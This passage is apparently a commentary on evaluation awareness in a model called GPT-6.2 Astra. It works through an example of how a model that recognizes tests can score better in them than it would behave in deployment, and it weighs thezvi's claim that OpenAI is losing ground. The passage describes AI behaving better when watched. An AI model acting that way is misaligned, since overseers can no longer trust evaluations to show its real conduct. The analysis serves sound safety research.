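GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning that it more often seemed to recognize that it was being tested. This makes all these comparisons harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better there than in real use. Suppose two models each break a rule in 10% of cases when they don't notice a test and never when they do. If the first notices half of the tests and the second notices 90%, they will break it in 5% and 1% of tests, even though they would behave identically in deployment.

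thezvi argues that similar alignment scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since tests become more misleading as models improve. That is a reasonable concern, but the scores alone can't confirm it, because awareness of a test doesn't always change what a model does. To find out, OpenAI would have to compare the model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, or make the same model less able to recognize the tests and see whether its scores get worse.
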